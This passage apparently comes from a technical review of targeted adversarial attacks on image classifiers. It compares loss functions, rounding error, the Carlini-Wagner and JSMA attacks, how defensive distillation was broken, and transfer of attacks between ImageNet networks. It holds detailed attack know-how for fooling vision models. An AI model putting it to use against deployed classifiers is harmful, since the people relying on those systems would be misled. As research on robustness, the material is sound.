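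- An older remedy, the Po+Trip loss, makes the gradient grow as the attack goes on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does badly because its steps become too large, but with signed steps their length is fixed.

### Which competing classes the gradient opposes

In the later state of the example, dividing the cross-entropy weights by 0.00038 gives 0.12, −1 and 0.88, while the raw logit loss has weights of 0, −1 and 0. After this scaling, both losses push the target logit up equally hard, and the only difference is that cross-entropy also pushes the competing logits down.

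This difference can reverse a signed step. If increasing a pixel value would raise the target's logit by 3 units and the third class's by 5, and leave the true class's unchanged, a step on the raw logit loss increases the value. Under cross-entropy, the third class's weighted rise of 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 exceeds the target's rise of 3, so the step decreases the value. At the starting logits of 6, 1 and 3, the cross-entropy step would also have increased it, because the third class had little weight then.

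Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation of this type for the margin loss, suggesting that suppressing other classes is unnecessary for transfer and can keep the target's logit from getting as high as possible. Weng and colleagues' curves for cross-entropy fit this explanation. The logits of the target and its leading competitors all rose quickly at first. The target's average lead over the 20 strongest competing classes then levelled off at about 10 and stayed roughly constant while the logits fell together.

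Weng and colleagues attribute the plateau to vanishing weights on the competing classes. But their explanation of why a high temperature behaves like the raw logit loss relies on signed steps, which also remove the shrinking factor from ordinary cross-entropy. The lead kept growing at $T = 5$, and in exact arithmetic the temperature can affect a signed attack only through how it divides the push among the competing classes. Concentrating the push on a few leading competitors is therefore probably part of the problem.

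At each step, a signed cross-entropy attack moves in the direction that should most improve the log-odds, yet it ends with a smaller lead than an attack whose loss doesn't include the lead. Apparently, choosing the best direction for each small step doesn't produce the best result after 300 steps. It remains unclear why this happens in these networks.

### Rounding error

The vanishing-gradient explanation may still hold in practice because computers use finite-precision arithmetic. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that taking the sign of the cross-entropy gradient doesn't help once its largest entry falls below numerical precision, which they put at about $10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers. The computed gradient is then zero, so its sign gives the attack no direction.

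This is only partly right, because a 32-bit number can be as small as about $10^{-38}$, so a gradient of $10^{-8}$ still has a sign. The problem comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) analyses it for training networks, and the formulas are the same for an attack. Standard software computes $p_t$ first and then subtracts 1. When the log-odds exceed about 16.6, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the target's weight becomes exactly zero. The competing classes' weights are computed without this subtraction and stay nonzero until the log-odds reach about 88.

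In one of Barron and colleagues' examples, the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first is the target. The true derivative for the target is about −0.00000003, but standard software returns zero. The software correctly computes the other two derivatives, which are positive and about half that size.

A signed attack in this state would keep moving, but it would follow a faulty gradient that pushes the competing logits down without pushing the target's up. Suppose that increasing a pixel value adds 5 units to the target's logit and 2 to every other logit. The target's lead would grow by 3, so the value should go up. But because the target's weight is zero, the computed gradient includes only the 2-unit increase in the competing logits, and the attack moves the value down.

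This could make the logits fall together, as they did in Weng and colleagues' experiment, but there the average logits began to fall too early for rounding to be a likely explanation. The log-odds can't exceed the lead over the strongest competitor, so an average lead of 10 over the top 20 puts the average log-odds at 10 or below. At 10, the target's weight is about −0.000045, hundreds of times larger than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Some of the 50 images may still have passed the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. Rounding would be a more serious problem for an attack that computed the loss in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, for which Barron and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.5.

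Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, treat rounding as a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks make models look more robust than they are. They analyse the rounding error relative to the size of the gradient, for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds. To reduce this error, they divide the logits by the gap between the largest two and multiply them by a factor that minimizes the bound on the error, recalculating the gap and the factor at every iteration.

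The rescaled cross-entropy was tested in 100-iteration attacks on defended networks, measuring how many images each network still labelled correctly. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.1% under ordinary cross-entropy and 40.1% under the rescaled version. The margin loss, which uses no exponentials, also lowered it to 40.1%. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks under the same L-infinity budget, accuracy was only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points lower with rescaling than without it.

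These experiments raised the loss of the true class, and rounding affects such an attack earlier than a targeted one. If the model is very confident in the true class, the gradient of that class's loss can round to zero before the attack makes any progress. A targeted attack starts with a target probability near zero, so the target logit's weight in the gradient is close to −1 and rounds to zero only after the target has a large lead. This rounding can limit how far the attack extends the target's lead on the source model, but it can't stop the attack from reaching the target class there.

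Yu and colleagues' rescaling also changes the temperature, which alters how the attack divides its push among the competing classes. The smaller gains could therefore come from this or from the change in rounding error. Barron and colleagues' formula would allow a cleaner test, since it computes the target's weight as the negative of the sum of the other classes' weights, without changing the temperature.

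## Finding the smallest change that produces the target label

Signed attacks fix a perturbation budget and try to reach the target class within it. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack instead looked for the smallest change that produces the target label, and Carlini and Wagner made this search much more reliable. The distances it finds also give a success rate for every budget. If the search reaches the target on three images at L2 distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, its success rate is one third at a budget of 0.6 and two thirds at a budget of 1. Each distance is an upper bound on the minimum, because a better search might find a closer image.

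### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with an objective $f$, which should be zero or below when the image has the target label. They then solve

$$\text{minimize } \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x').$$

The constant $c$ multiplies the objective $f$, not the distance as in Szegedy and colleagues' version, so raising $c$ puts more weight on reaching the target. The final attack uses the margin loss, with its confidence threshold $\kappa$, as $f$.

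The pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of ensuring this. Clipping the image after every step interferes with optimizers that carry information from one step to the next, such as those with momentum. Clipping inside the objective leaves a value stuck once it has gone well past the limit, because its gradient there is zero. The third way is to optimize a new variable $w$ that can take any value:

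$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, $x'$ always lies between 0 and 1. A $w$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a $w$ of 2 gives about 0.98. The attack can then use any ordinary optimizer, and Carlini and Wagner chose Adam because it converged fastest.

On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use an outer binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. That choice gave a distance within 5% of the one for the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

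```
given: image x, target class t, confidence κ

choose a starting value of c
repeat for each step of the binary search:
    w ← the value that gives x' = x
    repeat until the step limit:
        x' ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        change w to lower ‖x' − x‖² + c · f(x')
    if x' reached the target: record it if it is the closest yet; lower c
    otherwise: raise c
round the closest image to whole pixel values
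```

The full attack also repeats the descent from several random points near the original image, in case one descent ends in a poor local minimum.

Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 when they measure distances. If a step moves the image well into the target's region, only the distance term has a gradient, so the optimizer moves the image back towards the original until the target class scores only slightly higher than any other class.

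If an attack only just moves an image into the target class, rounding can undo it. A pixel changed from 128 to 128.4 is stored as 128, and enough such losses can move the image back out of the class. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner search greedily over whole pixel values, changing one at a time. This search never failed in their tests, and their success rates count only images with whole pixel values.

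This method takes a lot of computation. In the comparison of objectives below, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradient computations per attack, compared with 20 for the iterated sign attack with a budget of 16. Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, so most of the 10,000 iterations were a precaution.

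### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after testing seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST images. In the table below, $(x)^+$ means the larger of $x$ and 0, and $\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$ is a smooth version of it. All results use the tanh change of variables. Each cell gives the mean L2 distortion over successful attacks, then the success rate.

| Objective | Random target | Hardest target |
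|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy of the target | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| $f_2$: $(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| $f_3$: softplus$(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| $f_4$: $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| $f_5$: a logarithm of the target probability | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
| $f_6$: $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
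| $f_7$: softplus$(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

The average distortions for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ are misleadingly low because they leave out the images on which the attack failed. This omission also explains why these averages are lower for the hardest targets than for random ones. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer, is the worst only among the four objectives that always succeeded. Its distortion was 25% higher than that of the logit margin $f_6$ for random targets and 29% higher for the hardest.

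The three objectives that often failed use probabilities directly, while the four that always succeeded use logits or the logarithm of a probability. Taking the logarithm largely undoes the exponential in softmax. An objective can therefore work well without logits, as $f_5$ does. It uses the logarithm of a probability and came within 3% of the margin for random targets.

The formulas printed for $f_1$ and $f_5$ can't be the ones that produced these results. The first is $-J + 1$, where $J$ is the target's cross-entropy, so minimizing it would raise the target's loss and push the image away from the target class. The second is $-\log(2p_t - 2)$, which is undefined because $p_t$ is never more than 1. The simplest corrections are $J - 1$ and $-\log(2p_t)$. The latter equals $J - \log 2$, so the two would differ only by a constant and have identical gradients, yet the measured distortions for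 random targets differ by about a fifth. The constants would matter if the search judged success by whether $f$ was zero or below, but $J - 1$ would then be the easier test to pass and should have given the smaller distortion, not the larger. At least one of the tested functions must therefore have been something else, so the table is weak evidence of how much worse ordinary cross-entropy performs than the margin loss.

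The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because the comparison of objectives may have reported squared distances. Its MNIST figures for the margin objective $f_6$ are 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. These are close to the squares of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, the mean distances Carlini and Wagner give for their finished L2 attack in their later comparison with other attacks. If the earlier figures are squared distances, cross-entropy needed only about 12% more distance than the margin objective for random targets.

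The choice between tanh and clipping mattered less for the good objectives. With $f_6$ and random targets, clipping after each step did slightly better than tanh (3.41 against 3.47), and clipping inside the objective did clearly worse (4.11).

### Why a fixed c suits some objectives badly

Carlini and Wagner argue that a single $c$ has to balance distance against the objective for the whole descent, which works only if the two terms stay in roughly the same proportion. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep.

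For an objective such as $f_4$, $c$ must be very large to move the image at all, but is then far too large once the image has moved. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. With $c$ averaging $10^6$ for $f_4$, the descent moves in whatever direction lowers the objective most easily, regardless of distance.

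They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it doesn't fit. At the three-class example's starting logits of 6, 1 and 3, the derivative of the target's probability with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1 - p_t)$, or about 0.006. It rises to 0.25, about forty times larger, when the probability reaches one half. Over the same range, the derivative of cross-entropy only falls from 0.994 to 0.5 in size. A single $c$ should therefore suit cross-entropy about as well as it suits the margin until the image reaches the target's region.

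The two objectives behave differently after that. Suppose there are two classes, and the target's log-odds start at −5 and rise by 5 for each unit of L2 distance, so the border is at a distance of 1. With the margin objective $f_6$, any $c$ above 0.4 puts the best solution exactly on the border. Cross-entropy puts it there only when $c$ is 0.8. If $c$ is ten times larger, the best solution for cross-entropy is at a distance of about 1.5, because the loss keeps falling inside the target's region. A precise search for $c$ would remove this disadvantage, so the disadvantage can explain a gap between the two objectives only where the search is imprecise.

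Ozbulak and colleagues reached the opposite ranking. In the experiment that gave every step the same total change, cross-entropy was not only the fastest loss to reach the target, as described earlier, but also did so with the smallest L2 distortion. The set-ups differ in several ways:

- Carlini and Wagner attacked a small MNIST network with ten classes, while Ozbulak and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet.
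- Carlini and Wagner penalized distance and searched for the best $c$. Ozbulak and colleagues had neither a distance penalty nor a search, and measured the change when the label first became the target.
- Rescaling every step to the same size removes the effect of a gradient that grows or shrinks, which is the effect that a fixed $c$ exposes.
- Ozbulak and colleagues' margin loss had separately adjusted multipliers for its two logits.

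One experiment therefore measures how directly each loss leads to the target, and the other measures how close to the original an image a long search can find. A loss could do well on the first and badly on the second. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the margin loss took only about 3% longer to compute than the fastest alternative, so Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow because of its search.

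### Solving a linear approximation

*JMA* avoids most of that search. Tondi and colleagues treat every logit as a linear function of the pixels near the current image, which turns the search for the smallest change $\delta$ into a standard problem:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\nabla z_t - \nabla z_i) \cdot \delta \geq z_i - z_t \;\; \text{for every } i \neq t$$

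Each condition requires the target's logit to at least equal one competing class's logit, and the attack solves for all the conditions together. If the network were linear, solving once would be enough. Otherwise, the attack takes a small step in the direction of the solution and solves again at the new image. Once it reaches the target class, it searches back towards the previous image for a smaller change that still produces the target label.

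Tondi and colleagues tested JMA on 200 images of German traffic signs. With a large step, it reached the target on 98% of them in an average of 2.5 seconds. Their best setting for Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 82% in 1,885 seconds, but with less than a fifth of the mean squared error. With a smaller step, JMA reached 81% in 7.4 seconds, with about twice the error of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The error figures cover only successful attacks, so each may come from a different set of images. On an ordinary classifier, then, JMA is much faster but changes the image more. They designed it mainly for networks that output several labels at once or encode each class as a string of bits.

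### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 distance only counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses a greedy method instead, now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). For every pair of pixels, the attack uses the gradients of the logits to compute $\alpha$, how much increasing both pixels would raise the target's logit, and $\beta$, how much it would raise the sum of all the other logits. Among the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, the attack picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ and sets both pixels to their maximum. It repeats this until the label changes to the target or it has changed too many pixels.

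The attack uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, so it fails the second condition. Another has an $\alpha$ of −0.5 and a $\beta$ of −6, so it fails the first. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both conditions.

On MNIST, the attack made the classifier output the chosen digit in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, each taking less than a second. The successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. People correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.3% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more changed.

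The attack's computation grows with the square of the number of values in the image. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image form about 36 billion pairs, and the attack must consider them again at every step. Carlini and Wagner couldn't run it on ImageNet, and they listed its success rate there as 0% because it failed far more often without the search over pairs. The 0% reflects how much computation the attack needs and isn't evidence that the network resists it.

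Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack narrows down the set of pixels it can change, whereas JSMA builds that set up. It starts with every pixel free to change and runs their L2 attack. After each run, it freezes the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering the objective, estimated by multiplying the change by the gradient. It repeats this until the L2 attack can no longer reach the target using the remaining pixels. For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA.

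The L-infinity distance needs a different adjustment because its gradient acts only on the value that has changed most. An optimizer lowers that value while another rises to take its place. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalize every change above a threshold $\tau$. Whenever all the changes are below $\tau$, they multiply $\tau$ by 0.9 and continue.

### Defensive distillation

Several of the researchers behind JSMA also proposed a defence, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Defensive distillation has four steps:

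1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$ before softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images and record the probabilities it gives, still at temperature $T$.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels. For example, they might give a badly written 7 a 40% chance of being a 1. The researchers expected this to produce a smoother network whose output reacts less to small changes in the image. They supported the idea with the gradient of a probability with respect to the pixels, which simplifies to

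$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T} \Big( \nabla_x z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k \Big).$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the gradients of the softmax output with respect to the input smaller. According to Carlini and Wagner, JSMA's reported success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

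But a network trained with its logits divided by 100 can compensate by making them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature goes back to 1. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100.

If the logits in the three-class example grew from 6, 1 and 3 to 600, 100 and 300, the target's probability would be $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. A 32-bit number can't represent anything so small, so the probability and its gradient both round to zero, and an attack that uses the probabilities has no gradient to follow. JSMA normally uses logits, but its creators told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched it to probabilities to test the defence.

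Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest for any image, so the borders between classes don't move and every adversarial example still gets the same wrong label. Distillation also changes the network in other ways, which may move the borders somewhat, but larger logits alone can't provide any protection.

The first attack to break defensive distillation needed only small changes to JSMA. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by $T$ before computing the probabilities, which restored the gradients. They also picked one pixel at a time and scored it by a difference instead of a product. The modified attack reached the target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. It reached the target on only 86% of images with an ordinary network, but they warn that they had tuned the attack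 for the distilled network.

JSMA also fails on the distilled network when it uses logits, and their explanation for this is less convincing. They point out that JSMA weights changes in all logits equally, so it can reject a useful pixel because that pixel raises the logit of a class with no chance of winning. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw. However, scaling all the logits by the same factor scales every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by that factor too, so the attack chooses the same pixels. Distillation must therefore also have changed how the logits respond relative to one another.

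The attacks with the margin objective succeeded every time. The margin's gradient doesn't pass through softmax, and if the logits are 100 times larger, the search can choose a smaller $c$. The following averages are for random targets, with the distilled networks trained at a temperature of 100:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
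| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This fits their MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity distances their attack needed by about 80%, though from a very low level. When they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation with the L2 distance (−0.05), while JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as temperature rose, as before.

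Carlini and Wagner also got Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack to work by giving it the margin objective, and they note that dividing the logits by $T$ inside cross-entropy would also have fixed it. Even without either change, when a targeted attack uses cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit starts close to −1, however large the logits are. The gradient vanishes at the start only if the software computes the target's probability, rounds it to zero and then tries to differentiate its logarithm.

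This may be why *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) found that a simple targeted gradient-sign attack also gets past defensive distillation. But Carlini and Wagner cite a finding that the fast gradient sign method still fails when the attacker divides the logits by $T$, and say they don't know why.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker can get around such a defence by computing the perturbation on another network. Carlini and Wagner did this by attacking an ordinary MNIST network with a high $\kappa$ and giving the resulting images to the distilled one. Nearly all such images transferred between two ordinary networks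 once $\kappa$ reached about 20, and nearly all transferred to the distilled network at a $\kappa$ of 40.

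## How the objective affects transfer to an unseen model

Targeted transfer is much harder on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, than on MNIST. An adversarial image that one ImageNet network assigns to the target class often gets a different label from another network. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about which loss works best for targeted transfer.

### Why errors transfer more readily than chosen labels

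Liu and colleagues measured transfer between five ImageNet networks, which were three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, and gave each a target class with a very different meaning from the true one. They ran untargeted and targeted versions of their Adam attack on one network and tested the resulting images on the other four. The second network misclassified the untargeted images 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. It gave the targeted images their target label 0% to 4% of the time, and larger changes to the images didn't help. Even when Liu and colleagues counted a target label anywhere in the second network's top five, the best pair reached only 10%.

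Their label maps around the anemone fish photograph suggest a reason. The region that a network labels correctly has almost the same border on all five networks, so moving the image out of it on one network usually moves it out on the others too. The first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient was "orange" on all three ResNets, so networks can also share a wrong label. But farther from the original image, the labels differed from network to network, even among the ResNets. A target class with an unrelated meaning is more likely to lie in this farther area than just across the border.

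Even untargeted attacks needed a large change to the image to transfer well. Liu and colleagues' untargeted images with a root-mean-square change below 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale fooled the source model but transferred poorly. The figures above come from images that changed by about 23 on the same scale.

Zhao and colleagues give a different explanation. When they let perturbations grow without limit, the results looked somewhat like the target class. They conclude that a chosen label transfers to other networks through features that both those networks and people recognise, whereas patterns that mean nothing to people are enough to cause an error.

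A perturbation usually has a weaker effect on a network it wasn't computed on, so it helps to continue the attack after the source model predicts the target. In the three-class example, moving the logits from 6, 1 and 3 to 2, 12 and 4 changes them by −4, 11 and 1. Suppose a second network starts from the same logits, but the perturbation changes them only 30% as much. They become 4.8, 4.3 and 3.3, and the network still predicts the correct class. If the attacker continues until the changes on the source model have doubled, the second network's logits become 3.6, 7.6 and 3.6, and it predicts the target. Real networks also differ in which logits a perturbation moves, but the example shows how two losses that both succeed on the source model can transfer very differently.

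### The Poincaré and triplet losses

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, blamed poor transfer on two faults of cross-entropy. The first is that its gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises, so new gradients add little to the accumulated momentum and successive steps become nearly identical. Li and colleagues call this "noise curing". But they observed it even when the attack rescaled every gradient to the same size, so shrinking gradients can't be the whole cause. With a decay factor of 1, the last of 20 rescaled gradients has only a twentieth of the total weight, so the direction would settle under any loss.

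To stop the gradient from shrinking, they replaced cross-entropy with a distance in the Poincaré ball, a ball of radius one in which distances grow without limit towards the edge:

$$L_{\text{Po}} = \text{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u - v\|_2^2}{(1 - \|u\|_2^2)(1 - \|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ has 0.9999 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. The value is not 1 because $v$ would then lie on the edge, infinitely far from every point inside. In the three-class example, the distance falls from 10.75 to 8.85 when the logits change from 6, 1 and 3 to 2, 12 and 4.

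The length of this loss's gradient with respect to $u$ is $2/(1 - \|u\|_2^2)$, which grows as $u$ approaches the edge. Between the two states in the example, it rises from 3.7 to about 4.1. With 1,000 classes, however, $u$ is likely to stay near the centre. If the target's logit is 30 and the other 999 have an average absolute value of 1, the target's entry in $u$ is only about 0.03, and the gradient's length is barely above 2. In that range, the loss mainly raises the target logit's share of the summed absolute logits. In Li and colleagues' measurements, averaged over ten images, the gradient grows only mildly.

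Their second complaint is that cross-entropy brings an image close to the target class without requiring it to move far from the true one. They therefore added a triplet loss, which compares the output's similarity to the two classes. In terms of the logits, it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{|z_y| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + 0.007\right),$$

and it has a weight of 0.01 in the total loss. In the example, it is 0.744 at the start and zero at 2, 12 and 4. It reaches zero once the target's logit leads the true class's by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector, so it can't extend the lead any further.

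Li and colleagues computed images on five ImageNet networks at once, with a budget of 16 and 20 steps, and tested them on a sixth. They repeated this with each of the six networks held out in turn. The average targeted success rates on the held-out network were:

| Loss | With random resizing | With smoothed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.1% | 30.6% |
| Poincaré | 35.9% | 38.3% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 38.0% | 39.4% |

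Most of the improvement came from the Poincaré loss. When used alone, however, it left more images that the held-out network still labelled correctly, and adding the triplet loss reduced the number of these images. Held-out networks with adversarial training were much harder to fool. With smoothed gradients, the combined loss reached 8.4% to 18.1% on three of them, compared with 6.1% to 13.7% for cross-entropy.

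### Running the attack for longer

Zhao and colleagues objected that 20 steps are too few to compare losses. Researchers had adopted short runs from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly, but targeted attacks need far more steps. They used 1,000 ImageNet-like images from the NIPS 2017 competition, each with an assigned target class, and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 16 out of 255. They tested transfer between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Every attack combined momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. Running 300 steps took about three seconds per image.

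From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the targeted success rates were:

| Steps | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 53.0% | 63.3% |
| 300 | 42.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% |

At 20 steps, the three losses are hard to tell apart, since a rate near 27% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points. By 300 steps, the raw logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. Its rate rose 9 points over the last 200 steps, so it may not have converged.

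The advantage depends heavily on the two networks. These are the rates after 300 steps for some of the other pairs:

| Source model | Second network | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 30.4% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13.2% |
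| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

When VGG-16 is the source model, the raw logit loss sometimes works and the other two losses almost never do. All three do badly when Inception-v3 is the source or the target. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet and DenseNet are better source models because of their skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers. They attribute Inception-v3's resistance to its heavily engineered design, but they leave both questions to future work. Transfer also isn't symmetric. With the raw logit loss, attacks succeed 72.5% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 but only 43.7% of the time in the opposite direction.

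Zhao and colleagues also repeated the type of test that Li and colleagues had used, in which the held-out network resembles some of the source models. The averages over six held-out networks were:

| Steps | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.6% | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| 100 | 87.7% | 84.4% | 88.1% |

Li and colleagues' result holds at 20 steps, where their loss beats cross-entropy by 5 points, but by 100 steps it is 3 points behind. The raw logit loss is only 0.4 points ahead of cross-entropy at 100 steps, so this test can't show which of the two is better. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack also did better after 20 steps than Li and colleagues' best loss had (51.6% against 39.4%). Zhao and colleagues combined techniques that Li and colleagues had mostly tested separately, and took steps of 2 units instead of 0.8. These differences in set-up apparently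 mattered more than the change of loss.

In a harder version, where no source model resembled the held-out network, the raw logit loss did best by a large margin, and the Poincaré and triplet loss was sometimes the worst of the three. But when Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and set no limit on the change, the Poincaré and triplet loss did better from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (88.1% against 84.1%), while the raw logit loss did better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 (74.2% against 67.8%).

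### Spreading the push over the competing classes

In 2023, Weng and colleagues reran the single-model comparison with Zhao and colleagues' code and images, and averaged five runs. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, their results after 300 steps were within 1 point of the originals for all three losses. They found that the target's lead soon stopped growing under cross-entropy, and stopped slightly later under the Poincaré and triplet loss.

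Their main remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature before applying cross-entropy. After 300 steps, the rates were:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 2 | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
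| Temperature 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Temperature 20 | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Raw logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |

A temperature of 0.5 concentrates the downward push on the strongest competing classes and transfers worst, which fits the poor transfer of the margin loss. Temperatures of 5 and 10 do better than the raw logit loss by about 4 to 6 points when the source model is ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. Pushing competitors down therefore seems to help on these source models, provided the attack spreads the push widely enough, although Zhao and colleagues had suggested that an attack doesn't need to push them down at all. Spreading the push gives no such benefit when the source model is VGG-16.

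*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes SupHigh, another attack that acts on more than the leading competitor. It pushes down every label in which the model has high confidence.

The best temperature varies with the source model, and an attacker can't easily measure it without access to the second network. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two largest. (They call this margin-based calibration, but it isn't Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.) Once the target class has the largest logit, its rescaled logit is always exactly 1 above the next largest, so its probability stays below 0.74 however long the attack runs. On the three transfers in the table, this method reached 76.5%, 47.2% and 14.5%, which is close to the results with the best temperature for each, and it needed no tuning.

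Their other loss uses the angle between the features $\phi$ from the layer before the logits and the target's weight vector $W_t$:

$$L_{\text{angle}} = -\frac{W_t \cdot \phi}{\|W_t\| \, \|\phi\|}$$

An attack on the raw logit can succeed partly by making the feature vector $\phi$ longer. If $\phi$ doubles in length without changing direction, the target's logit roughly doubles, but the angle loss stays the same. The attack can lower the angle loss only by turning $\phi$ towards the target's weight vector.

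From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the angle loss alone reached 77.2%, and combining it with a temperature of 5 reached 82.4%. The combination helped even more from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, where it reached 61.9%, compared with 47.5% for the temperature alone. But from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the angle loss alone reached 0.5% and the combination 2.3%. Raising the temperature to 20 increased the combination's result to 13.3%, about the same as the raw logit loss. Weng and colleagues don't explain the poor transfer from VGG-16.

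### Adjusting the logits to the image and the network

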